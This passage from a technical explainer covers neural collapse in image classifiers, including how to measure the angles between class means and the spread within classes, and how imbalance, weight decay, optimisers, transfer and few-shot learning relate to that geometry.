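| Probability, loss, logit margin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single logit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feature norm | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ratio of two feature norms | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
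| Length of a centred class weight | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Angle between feature vector and uncentred class weight | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Angle between uncentred class means | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Angle between uncentred class weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Angle between centred class means | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Angle between centred class weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
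| Angle between a centred class mean and its centred class weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label of the nearest class mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Within-class spread, tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if Σ_B has full rank |

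## Measuring the angles between classes

Moving the origin, rescaling the features and rotating them all leave the angles between centred class means unchanged, so these angles are a reasonable way to describe how a network places its classes relative to one another. The measurement takes four steps:

1. Compute the class means from the training images and centre them.
2. Compute the lengths of the centred means and divide their standard deviation by their average. This ratio, the *coefficient of variation*, is 0 when all lengths are equal.
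3. Compute the cosine between every pair of centred means. There are 45 pairs for 10 classes and 499,500 for 1,000. Record the standard deviation of the cosines as well as their average, and list the closest pairs.
4. Put the centred means into one matrix and the centred class weights into another, scale both matrices to total length 1, and compute the distance between them.

The distance in step 4 is √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine between the two matrices, each flattened into a vector. It is 0 when every class weight is the same positive multiple of its class mean, and 1.41 when weights and means are unrelated. Steps 2 and 3 also apply to the class weights.

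### Why the average cosine is no evidence

In a simplex arrangement, the cosine between any two centred class means is −1/(K−1), which is −0.111 for 10 classes and −0.001 for 1,000. Comparing the average measured cosine with this value does not show whether the means form a simplex, because any set of centred means with equal lengths has this average, whatever the network has learned.

The proof takes one line. Call the centred means m_1 to m_K and let each have length r. Because of the centring they sum to zero, so

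0 = ‖m_1 + … + m_K‖² = K r² + K(K−1) r² × (average cosine)

Dividing by K r² gives an average cosine of −1/(K−1). This argument doesn't depend on training, so it also holds for an untrained network. Unequal lengths change the average only slightly. If v is the coefficient of variation of the lengths and we weight each cosine by the product of its two lengths, the average is −(1 + v²)/(K − 1 − v²). For ten classes and v = 0.2, that is −0.116, compared with −0.111 for equal lengths.

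The table compares three ways to place four centred means of equal length. In the last one, the network can't distinguish the two classes within each pair.

| Arrangement | Pairwise cosines | Average | Standard deviation | Effective directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron (simplex arrangement) | Six of −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 3 |
| Square | Four of 0, two of −1 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 2 |
| Two merged pairs, opposite each other | Two of 1, four of −1 | −0.33 | 0.94 | 1 |

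These cases differ only in how much the cosines scatter, and the acceptable amount of scatter depends on the number of classes. The cosines between random directions in 2,048 dimensions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or 0.022. For 1,000 classes, this is about 22 times the size of the target cosine, but it is still small enough that a plot of the cosines would look close to ideal even if the class means pointed in random directions.

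The last column of the table expresses the scatter as an effective number of directions, a scale that works for any number of classes. When the class vectors have equal lengths, this number is K/(1 + (K−1)q), where q is the average squared cosine over all pairs. A simplex arrangement reaches the maximum, K−1. A standard deviation of 0.022 in the cosines gives 8.96 effective directions out of a possible 9 with ten classes, but only about 670 out of 999 with 1,000 classes.

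### The 2020 measurements

Papyan and colleagues took these measurements on seven image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), clothing (FashionMNIST), three collections of small photos (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10) and ImageNet. They trained 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), using 10 learning rates per family on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets. The curves show the 21 networks they selected, one for each combination of dataset and family. Training used SGD with momentum and weight decay and ran for 300 or 350 passes through the data. Each dataset had the same number of images in every class.

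During training, the lengths of the class means became more equal, as did those of the class weights. The standard deviation of the cosines fell towards zero for both, and the average absolute difference between the cosines and −1/(K−1) also fell. The squared distance between the scaled weights and means shrank, as did the within-class spread, which the next section covers. On test images, the last layer's label matched the label of the nearest training mean more and more often. These changes continued well after the training error was practically zero.

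Not all of these findings are independent. If the centred means have equal lengths and equal cosines, the cosines must equal −1/(K−1). The same value is informative for the class weights, which are not centred, because weights of equal length have that average cosine only if they sum to zero. The alignment of weights and means also follows from the other findings if the classifier is the *max-margin classifier*, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every example a margin of at least 1. The 2018 theorem on fixed feature vectors shows that gradient descent on cross-entropy almost always approaches this classifier if the classes are separable. Papyan and colleagues prove that if each class has shrunk to its mean and the means form a simplex arrangement, the max-margin weights are proportional to the centred means and the classifier assigns each example to the class with the nearest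 mean. The alignment they measured is therefore more a consistency check than a separate discovery.

They also compared test accuracy when the training error first reached zero with test accuracy at the end of training. Accuracy rose for 18 of the 21 networks, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 (77.2% to 76.6%) and for two of the three ImageNet networks, the ResNet (65.4% to 64.5%) and the DenseNet (65.0% to 62.4%). The smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label, measured as a fraction of the image's length, grew by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, so a few networks account for most of the average gain. The comparison can't separate the effect of the geometry from the effects of longer training and the two learning rate drops in each run.

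Koromilas and colleagues argue that standard cross-entropy training rarely reaches the simplex arrangement, because lengthening the features lowers the loss without improving the angles. Their disagreement with the 2020 results is about how close the angles must be to count as reaching it. The 2020 curves show movement towards the arrangement under favourable conditions (balanced classes, weight decay, long training), and most ordinary training runs lack at least one of these.

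### Why cross-entropy favours equal angles

The explanation comes from the unconstrained features model. Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, fix the lengths of its feature vectors and class weights and show that at the minimum each class weight points the same way as its feature vector. If u_k is the direction of class k and α the product of the two lengths, the loss for class i is then

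log(1 + the sum, over every other class j, of exp(α(u_j · u_i − 1)))

The rest of the argument has three steps:

1. The exponential function is convex, so an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. For a given average cosine between class i and its rivals, the loss is therefore lowest when all the rivals have the same cosine. One close rival costs more than a distant one saves.
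2. The loss is also a convex function of that average cosine, so the total over all classes is lowest when every class has the same average.
3. The squared length of u_1 + … + u_K can't be negative, so the average cosine over all pairs can't fall below −1/(K−1). It reaches that value only if the directions sum to zero.

Only a simplex arrangement satisfies all three conditions. With α = 4, the loss is 0.014 for the tetrahedron in the table, 0.036 for the square and 0.69 for the merged pairs. All three have the same average cosine, so the differences come only from the first step. The third step uses the average-cosine identity again, but here the directions sum to zero because of optimisation, whereas in a measurement centring guarantees this.

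*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* replaces the fixed lengths with penalties on the squared entries of features, weights and biases, which is closer to ordinary weight decay. The minimum is again a simplex arrangement. The paper also proves that, with more dimensions than classes, every local minimum is a global minimum, and at any other point where the slope is zero, some direction leads further down. At the minimum, the feature length divided by the weight length is √(λ_W/(λ_H n)), which depends only on the weight penalty λ_W, the feature penalty λ_H and the number of images per class n, not on the content of the images.

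Even when the loss has a good minimum, training can approach it slowly or unsteadily. In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) follow the whole path of gradient descent with infinitely small steps in the model without penalties. They prove that it always ends in the simplex arrangement if the number of classes is a power of two and training starts from a special family of points. With eight or more classes, natural measures of distance from the arrangement can rise before they fall, and some starting points can keep the system near a different arrangement for an arbitrarily long time. They add that small random starting values steer training away from such cases. A temporary rise in the scatter of the cosines should therefore be uncommon, and it doesn't rule out later convergence.

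The model contains no images, which limits what we can learn from a simplex arrangement. Exchanging the positions of any two classes leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in the model would put cats nearer to dogs than to lorries. *A Geometric Analysis* fixed the class weights at the corners of a simplex arrangement before training, without regard to which class got which corner, and reached about the same accuracy on digits and CIFAR-10 as with trained weights. The model also predicts this arrangement when the labels are meaningless, as a later section discusses. The model's predictions apply only to training images. In the paper's experiments, ResNet18 networks trained with three different optimisers all came close to the arrangement but had noticeably different test accuracies.

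### When some classes are rare

Every result so far assumes classes of equal size. Koromilas and colleagues note that imbalance distorts the arrangement and slows convergence, and in severe cases the rare classes merge. Fang, He, Long and Su named this merging *minority collapse* in 2021.

A short calculation in the penalised model shows how merging can lower the training objective. Take N images in all and two rare classes with n images each, and start with the two merged: they share one class weight and one feature vector. Now move the two weights apart by ±ε and the two feature vectors apart by ±δ, along a direction that no other class uses. To leading order, the average cross-entropy falls by 2nεδ/N. The penalties rise by λ_W ε² + λ_H n δ², which at the cheapest ratio of ε to δ equals 2εδ√(λ_W λ_H n). Separating the classes therefore lowers the objective only if

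n > N² λ_W λ_H

With 50,000 images, λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.00001, the threshold is 250 images per class. Below it, the two class weights are identical, so if the biases are also equal, the network gives both classes the same logit for every input. More training won't separate the weights, because the objective is at its minimum when they are identical.

Imbalance alone is not enough to merge classes. As the penalties shrink to zero, so does the threshold, and every class keeps its own direction. According to work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues that Garrod and colleagues summarise, the angles still depart from the simplex arrangement by an amount that depends on the imbalance ratio and the number of classes. Measured pairwise cosines close to 1 among the rare classes therefore suggest that weight decay is too strong for the number of examples, and moderately uneven cosines may reflect only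 class sizes.

### Weight decay, batch normalisation and the optimiser

When classes are balanced, weight decay has the opposite effect and helps even out the angles. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (Pan and Cao, 2023) explains this for networks whose loss is near its minimum but not at it, without treating the features as free variables. It proves that if the typical feature norm and the size of the class weights are limited, a nearly minimal loss forces the cosines within most classes and between most pairs of classes close to their ideal values. The guarantee is stronger when the norms are smaller. When they are large, many different sets of angles give almost the same loss.

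Batch normalisation matters because it ties the feature norm to a parameter that weight decay can shrink. If the normalisation is the last step before the final layer and adds no shift, the root-mean-square feature norm equals the length of its vector of trainable scales. In Pan and Cao's experiments, the contrast between same-class and different-class cosines was greatest with both batch normalisation and strong weight decay, which agrees with the direction of the theory. The theory's numerical guarantee is of little use, because its error term grows exponentially in the ratio of the number of classes to the weight decay. That ratio is 20,000 for ten classes at a common weight decay of 0.0005. Networks also don't usually apply batch normalisation directly before the last layer.

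Zhao and colleagues found that the form of weight decay matters as well as its strength. *Coupled* weight decay adds the penalty's slope to the gradient before the optimiser processes it, while *decoupled* weight decay shrinks the parameters in a separate step. The two are identical for plain SGD without momentum, but Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, which rescales coupled decay too. AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay, and Signum uses only the signs of the averaged gradients. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' final values for a small ResNet trained on clothing images, with training settings modelled on the 2020 study. The third column is the distance from step 4 (here with uncentred weights), and the fourth is the corresponding cosine.

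| Optimiser | Weight decay | Distance, weights to means | As a cosine | Class means' distance from simplex arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| SGDW | Decoupled | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Signum | Coupled | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| SignumW | Decoupled | 1.40 | 0.02 | 1.15 |

All six networks reached near-zero training error. A vector common to all of AdamW's class weights can't fully explain its poor alignment, because its centred class means are also further from the simplex arrangement than Adam's.

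A simpler explanation for the difference between SGD and SGDW may be that the same decay setting shrinks the weights about ten times as fast under SGD. SGD uses coupled decay, which is added to the gradient, so a momentum of 0.9 amplifies it about tenfold. SGDW applies decay separately from the gradient, so momentum doesn't amplify it. The amount of decay is a less convincing explanation for the difference between Adam and AdamW, because Zhao and colleagues varied it over a wide range and AdamW's values stayed higher.

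These results fit the earlier finding that SGD, Adam and LBFGS all approach the arrangement. The theorem in *A Geometric Analysis* assumes coupled decay, where the penalty is part of the loss. AdamW doesn't minimise that combined loss, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Uneven angles in a network trained with AdamW are weak evidence about the data unless a network trained with coupled decay shows them too.

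### More classes than dimensions

In d dimensions, at most d+1 directions can form a simplex arrangement. With more classes, the pairwise cosines can't all be negative. In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) work out the best arrangements for d+2 to 2d classes, using the unconstrained features model with vectors of length 1 and no biases. In the limit of a very large logit scale, the optimal arrangements are exactly those whose largest pairwise cosine is 0, and each feature vector equals its class's weight vector. For six classes in three dimensions, the directions point from the center of an octahedron to its corners, so each class is opposite one other class and at right angles to the remaining four.

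There can be several such arrangements. Six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus an opposite pair at right angles to it, or two triangles in planes at right angles to each other. The triangles have the lower loss at a logit scale of 1 (0.936 against 0.937), and the tetrahedron and pair have the lower loss at a scale of 5 (0.0203 against 0.0211). In the tetrahedron and pair, the cosines between classes are −1, −0.33 or 0. They differ only because six directions have to fit into four dimensions, so unequal cosines in a crowded space don't show that the network treats some classes as similar.

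Lu and Steinerberger prove that with very many classes in a fixed number of dimensions d, as when the classes are the words of a vocabulary, the optimal directions spread evenly over the whole sphere. Their cosines then have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, the same as for random directions, so this measure no longer differs between a well-spaced arrangement and a random one. The cosine of each class with its nearest neighbour still differs, because random directions leave some pairs much closer than others.

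### Classes on a circle

A network can also leave available dimensions unused. *Beyond Neural Collapse* studies networks trained to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. A simplex arrangement of the 97 possible answers would have 96 dimensions, but the class weights lie evenly spaced on a circle in two dimensions, as do the vectors that represent the input numbers. Neighbours on the circle can differ by a fixed number other than 1, and adding two numbers still corresponds to adding their angles.

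The average cosine is −0.010 for both the circle and the simplex arrangement, as the identity requires. The standard deviation is 0.70 for the circle and 0 for the simplex.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* attributes the circle to a trade-off between separation and complexity. With weights of length 1, the squared entries of the weight matrix sum to 97 in both arrangements, so a plain penalty on the last layer doesn't favour either. A penalty on the sum of the singular values favours the circle, because that sum is about 14 for the circle and 97 for the simplex. The paper uses such penalties to model the bias toward few dimensions that can arise from training several layers together. It concludes that the simplex's advantage in cross-entropy stays bounded as classes are added, while the circle's advantage in the penalty grows in proportion to the number of classes, K, so the circle has the lower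 total loss above a penalty strength of order 1/K.

That bound on the cross-entropy advantage holds only for a fixed logit scale, and a circle needs a very large scale to reach a low loss. Neighbouring classes on the circle are only 3.7° apart, so a margin of 5 requires a scale of about 2,400, compared with 5 for the simplex. The trade-off is probably only part of the explanation. Each input number also occurs in many sums, so training can't set each pair's feature vector independently, although the unconstrained features model assumes it can. A circle lets the network use the same representation of a number in every sum.

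### When similar classes lie closer together

Photos of cats and dogs are related much more loosely than the numbers in modular addition, which follow an exact rule. At the start of training, similar images tend to produce similar feature vectors, so the means of similar classes can be close before the network has learned any labels. Cross-entropy then works against this closeness, because it pushes a feature vector hardest away from the most probable wrong class.

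Suppose a feature vector has a cosine of 1 with the correct class, 0.1 with one of nine wrong classes, and −0.111 with each of the other eight. At a logit scale of 3, the loss pushes the feature vector away from the nearest wrong class 1.9 times as strongly as from any other. At a scale of 10 the ratio is 8, but the wrong classes together have only 0.02% of the probability, so hardly any push remains. A network whose logits grow quickly can therefore keep much of its early similarity structure, while with smaller logits and longer training that structure has time to fade. Papyan and colleagues describe the end point as one where no two classes are more easily confused than any other two.

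Disputed labels can instead draw similar classes together. Suppose 40% of shirt photos are labelled as T-shirts and 40% of T-shirt photos as shirts. If the network gives all shirts one feature vector and all T-shirts another, the loss is lowest when the two classes' logits differ by 0.41, as for the blurry photo earlier. The gaps between these logits and those of all other classes keep growing, so the difference between the two becomes relatively small and the angle between their weight vectors shrinks towards zero. Weight decay can merge the two classes completely. In the penalised model, the disputed labels reduce the benefit of separating them to a fifth, which raises the threshold for merging by a factor of 25, from 250 images per class to 6,250 in the earlier example. If the network instead memorises each photo's label, it can give differently labelled shirts different feature vectors,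 and the unconstrained features model again predicts equal angles. Whether training separates or merges similar classes therefore depends partly on whether the network has the capacity and time to memorise disputed labels.

A summary over all pairs can miss a few similar classes. Among 1,000 classes, a single pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds only about 0.001 to the standard deviation of otherwise equal cosines, so step 3 includes a list of the closest pairs. Repeating the measurement on networks trained from other random seeds helps to interpret that list. Under the unconstrained features model with balanced classes, every pair is equally likely to be closest, so if the same pairs are closest for every seed, the cause is presumably in the images or their labels.

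## Measuring the spread within classes

The angles between class means depend only on averages, so two networks can have identical angles even if one packs each class tightly around its mean and the other scatters the feature vectors so widely that neighbouring classes overlap. Some researchers argue that a small within-class spread lets a network learn new classes from a few examples, while others have found that it makes the features less useful for new tasks. They disagree partly because they measure the spread in different ways and on different images.

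### Three measures

The total variance of a class is the average squared distance of its feature vectors from the class mean. Rescaling the features changes it, so every useful measure divides it by something. Three are common:

- The *trace measure*, tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, is the one Papyan and colleagues used. Along each principal axis of the class means, it divides the within-class variance by the variance of the means, and it adds up these ratios.
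- The *class-distance normalised variance* compares two classes at a time. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define it as (Var_1 + Var_2) / (2‖μ_1 − μ_2‖²), where Var is the total variance of a class and μ its mean. The average over all pairs gives one value for the network.
- The *class-separation index* comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* It uses the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine. The index is one minus the average cosine distance within classes divided by the average over all pairs of examples. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean tighter classes.

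When classes are equal in size and every feature vector is scaled to length 1, one minus the index is the share of the total variance that lies within classes.

The trace measure counts only scatter in the directions in which the class means differ. For a simplex arrangement, it therefore equals twice the average normalised variance times the share of within-class variance in those directions. With ten classes and scatter spread evenly over 512 coordinates, that share is 9/512, which makes the trace measure about 28 times smaller than the normalised variance, so the two should never be shown on the same scale.

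The normalised variance and the trace measure also behave differently when classes merge. If two class means coincide exactly, the normalised variance of that pair is infinite. The trace measure misses the merger, because the means no longer differ in the direction that used to separate the pair, and the pseudo-inverse drops that direction. If the means almost coincide, the pseudo-inverse gives that direction a very large weight. It is therefore worth listing the pairs with the largest normalised variance next to any average.

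Shrinking within-class variance does not by itself show that the classes are becoming better separated, since the class means could be moving together just as fast. Galanti et al. (2022) note in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* that vanishing within-class variance implies vanishing normalised variance only if the means also stay well apart.

### The direction of the spread

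Suppose two class means are 4 apart and each class has a total variance of 2. The normalised variance is (2 + 2)/(2 × 16), or 0.125. Classifying each feature vector by the nearer mean puts the boundary halfway between the means, 2 from each.

If all the variance lies along the line between the means, the standard deviation along that line is 1.41. The boundary is then 1.41 standard deviations away, and the rule misclassifies about 8% of Gaussian examples. If the variance is instead spread evenly over 200 dimensions, the variance along the line is only 0.01. The standard deviation along it is then 0.1, so the boundary is 20 standard deviations away and the rule almost never makes an error.

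| Measure | All variance along the line | Variance spread over 200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised variance | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Class-separation index (origin at the midpoint) | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Trace measure | 0.25 | 0.00125 |
| Variance along the line, divided by squared distance | 0.125 | 0.000625 |
| Error of the midpoint rule | 8% | practically 0 |

The normalised variance is the same in both cases, and the class-separation index is even slightly higher for the first. The trace measure differs between the cases because there are only two classes, so their means differ in only one direction. With many classes, it averages over many directions and can fail to reveal a poorly separated pair.

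The 8% figure assumes a normal distribution. For any distribution with a variance of 2 along the line, the error can be as high as one third, by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality.

The fourth row gives the quantity that matters for the midpoint rule. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) base their analysis in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* on this kind of variance, measured only along the directions that separate classes. In self-supervised networks, which train without class labels, they found that this directional variance collapsed during training even where the ordinary normalised variance stayed large. A large normalised variance is therefore weak evidence that classes overlap.

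### Training images and held-out images

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether the spread vanishes on new images too. They separate three claims, each about a training set of fixed size and unlimited training time:

- *Train collapse*: all training images of a class converge to one point.
- *Strong test collapse*: every new image converges to the point of its most probable class.
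- *Weak test collapse*: every new image converges to one of K points, possibly the wrong one.

Strong test collapse is unrealistic because its definition covers training sets of every size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to identify the best possible label for every new image. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, for example by adding layers that replace the features with a code for the predicted class. But it requires a network to map a continuous range of images to K isolated points, which Hui and colleagues consider unlikely under ordinary training.

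The experiments used five image datasets and networks from the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families. Each network trained for 80,000 steps of SGD without data augmentation, reaching zero training error and a loss close to zero. Spread was measured as the within-class variance divided by the average squared length of the centred class means. For test images, the class means came from the test images themselves, while the measure of weak collapse used the centres of K clusters that an algorithm found without labels. The test spread did not become negligible in any setting and always stayed well above the training spread. The ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 showed neither form of test collapse. Even the training spread stayed clearly above zero in some cases on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10.

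In a second experiment, Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a VGG11 on subsets of the clothing images, stopping each run at a training loss of one millionth. With more images, the test spread fell but the training spread rose. Ranking these networks by training spread would put those trained on the least data first, although they generalise worst. Hui and colleagues expect the rise in training spread to vanish for every training-set size if training continues long enough.

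They also warn against concluding that the lower test spread caused the better accuracy, arguing that a network with fewer test errors must have less test spread anyway. The 200-dimensional example shows that this holds only for spread along the directions that separate classes, since spread in other directions could grow without causing errors.

Galanti and colleagues seem to contradict these results, since they claim that collapse does carry over to new images of the training classes. Their proof bounds the normalised variance V on new images by

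V(new) ≤ (V(training) + B)(1 + A)²

Here A is the error in the estimated class means, relative to the distance between them, and B contains similar errors in the means and in the average squared feature norm. Both typically shrink with the square root of the number of images per class, so four times as many images roughly halve them. With perfect train collapse, the bound becomes B(1 + A)², which is still above zero for any finite training set. More data lowers it, but more training on the same data does not. Hui and colleagues hold the data fixed and extend the training, so the two results are compatible. In practice, a tiny spread on training images is a poor guide to the spread on held-out images unless each class has many examples.

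Train collapse is not necessary for accuracy either. Hui and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks that were trained on each image at most once, and so never fitted a training set completely, matched the accuracy of networks that did.

### Tighter classes, weaker transfer

A common way to reuse a classifier is to keep its feature vectors and train a new last layer for a different task. Hui and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how collapse could ruin this. Ten types of image are grouped into two superclasses of five, and a network is trained to tell only the superclasses apart. If the features of new images collapse completely, every image maps to one of two points. A new classifier can give each point only one label, so it can recognise at most two of the ten types, and its accuracy cannot exceed 20%.

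The 20% ceiling comes from a theoretical argument that assumes test collapse, which the same paper did not find. The paper's experiments tested a milder version of the claim. In one, a small network learned to separate odd from even handwritten digits, using 1,000 images. In the other, a ResNet18 learned to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, using 20,000 images. Hui and colleagues saved each network at several points during this first task, measured its training spread, and then retrained the whole network to classify the original ten digits or eight image types. Networks with a smaller training spread before retraining did worse on the later task.

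This supports the argument but doesn't show that the spread is the cause. The more collapsed networks had also trained longer on the coarse task, and longer training may discard useful detail in earlier layers. The digit results come from 100 test images, so at 90% accuracy the standard error is 3 percentage points.

Kornblith and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale. They trained eight ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, froze the features, and fitted new linear classifiers on eight other datasets, including sets of food, car and pet photos. They also tried fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network. The table shows six of the losses. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, and squared error penalises the squared difference between logits and fixed targets.

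| Loss on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Class-separation index | Food, frozen features | Cars, frozen features | Average over eight datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 86.3% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.43 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 86.3% |
| Extra weight decay on the last layer | 77.7% | 0.57 | 70.6% | 50.3% | 86.4% |
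| Cosine loss | 77.9% | 0.64 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 85.6% |

Of the nine losses, ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy and the most spread within classes, but its frozen features transferred best to most datasets. The rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy across the losses was −0.93.

However, the losses differ in more than separation. With ordinary cross-entropy, 93% of the activations in the feature vector were above zero, but with the cosine loss and squared error fewer than 25% were. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the scale of the cosine loss. Lowering the scale from 100 to 20 raised the index from 0.24 to 0.63 and ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%, while accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 38.6%. Lowering it further to 12.5 left ImageNet accuracy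 at 77.6%, but the index rose to 0.77 and accuracy on cars dropped to 25.7%. This fits the earlier finding that, at a small scale, the loss keeps pulling on feature vectors until they line up with their class.

Tight classes did help with the classes the network was trained on. When Kornblith and colleagues refitted the ImageNet classifier using 40,000 held-out images, the features from ordinary cross-entropy did worst and the more separated features did better. They describe the more separated features as "overfit" to the pretraining classes rather than to the pretraining images. *CÆNL* gives newer evidence of the same benefit. It penalises the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter whenever that ratio exceeds a target set at the start. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 60% of the labels, this raised a ResNet50's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, to 73.4%, across ten training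 runs. The experiment measured accuracy on the training classes, so it doesn't show whether the penalty reduces transfer.

Fine-tuning removes most of the differences, as the last column shows. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses had similar representations except in the last few layers, which change a lot during fine-tuning anyway. An index measured at the last layer can therefore help detect problems with frozen features, but it is a weak predictor of how well the network will do after fine-tuning.

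### Structure inside a collapsed class

The 20% ceiling applies only if the spread is exactly zero. In practice some spread remains, and even a little can carry a lot of information. Suppose two superclasses are 4 apart, and each contains two subclasses whose means are 0.1 apart. Around each subclass mean, feature vectors scatter with a standard deviation of 0.01 along the line between the subclasses. The total variance of a superclass along that line is then 0.0026. Dividing this by the squared distance between the superclasses gives 0.00016, a value at which most people would call the features collapsed. Yet the midpoint between two subclasses is 5 standard deviations from either mean, so a new classifier could separate them almost perfectly. Separability depends on the distance between subclasses relative to the scatter around them, and a linear layer can magnify that distance with large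 weights.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found this kind of structure in trained networks. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet18 on the five labels until the trace measure was small and the class means were close to a simplex arrangement. They then projected the features of each merged class to two dimensions, split them into two groups with a clustering algorithm, and fitted a linear classifier to the ten resulting labels. The classifier reached more than 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, close to that of a network trained on all ten labels. With complete collapse on the test set, accuracy could not have exceeded 50%. The procedure used the original labels only to match the groups to class names at the end, but the number of groups in each merged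 class had to be specified in advance.

The two subclasses remained distinct even after 1,000 passes through the data. Their separation appeared early in training, before the merged labels had drawn them closer. The same order appeared in the reverse experiment, where Yang and colleagues split each class at random into two labels. The features first formed ten clusters, based on image content, and only later moved towards twenty, one for each label. The unconstrained features model can't produce this result because it doesn't include the images.

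How much structure survives depends on how different the subclasses look. CIFAR-100 has 20 natural superclasses of five classes each. After training on these superclasses, bicycles were mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains stayed apart from the bicycles. When the superclasses were random, their members stayed much more distinct. That result is less reassuring for practical use, since real labels usually group things that look alike.

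Yang and colleagues saw the fine structure in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay. They also studied a network with one hidden layer, trained on four Gaussian clusters that share two labels, and proved that examples from the same cluster end up much closer together than examples from different clusters with the same label. The proof covers a simplified loss and very high-dimensional inputs, so it shows one way the fine structure could arise but doesn't predict which architectures will have it.

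The scatter that remains within a class is not always informative. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with squared error and measured the correlations between units within each class, which capture the pattern of the scatter but not its size. They split each class at random into two halves and compared the patterns. A stable fine structure should look alike in both halves, but the difference between them grew as the trace measure fell by two orders of magnitude or more, ending at 14 to 242 times its initial value depending on the dataset. Part of the growth may come from units that ReLU has switched off for nearly all images of a class, because a correlation that depends on a few active images is unreliable. When they corrected for units that were completely inactive in many classes, the growth became smaller but remained. A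 claim that a collapsed class contains structure should therefore be supported by showing that the structure recurs in held-out images, as the 93% test did.

### Learning a new class from a few examples

The case for collapse is strongest in few-shot learning, where a network with frozen features must learn new classes from perhaps one or five examples each. The simplest method averages the examples of each new class and assigns an image to the nearest average. If a new class has little spread, even one example lies close to the true class mean. Galanti and colleagues argue that training on many classes, with many images each, makes new classes cluster tightly too. They assume that the training and new classes are random draws from the same population of classes. Galanti still gives this explanation in *Why Pretrained Classifiers Work So Well in Few-Shot Learning* (2026), and adds that collapse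 spreads the class centres apart.

A more detailed theory predicts the error from the shape of the clusters. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky published it in 2022, and Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, restate it. Approximate each class by an ellipsoid. If the two new classes have the same total variance and the same share s of it along the line between their means, the main terms of the theory reduce to

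error ≈ H(S), with S = (1/(2v)) / √( 1/(nD) + (1 + 1/n)·s/v )

Here v is the normalised variance, n is the number of examples per class, and H(S) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds S. D, the effective number of dimensions of the spread, is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal axes. It equals 200 if the variance is spread evenly over 200 dimensions.

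Three properties thus determine the error. Moving the means further apart lowers v, which lowers the error. The overlap term s/v measures how much of the spread lies along the line between the means, and the error rises as this term grows. With unlimited examples, only this term remains, and S becomes 1/(2√(sv)). In the example with all the variance along the line, S is 1.41, which again gives the midpoint rule's 8% error.

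The dimension D matters because there are few examples. The average of a few examples differs from the true class mean by a random vector, and a test image differs from that mean by another. In many dimensions the two vectors are nearly at right angles, so they rarely combine to cause a misclassification. Suppose the means are 4 apart and each class has a total variance of 32, so that the normalised variance is 2, which is 16 times as large as in the earlier example. For Gaussian classes, one example per class gives an error of about 29% if the variance is spread evenly over 20 dimensions, and about 4% if it is spread evenly over 200.

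If the classes' total variances differ, the class with the larger variance has more errors, because its average is less accurate and tends to be further from its own images.

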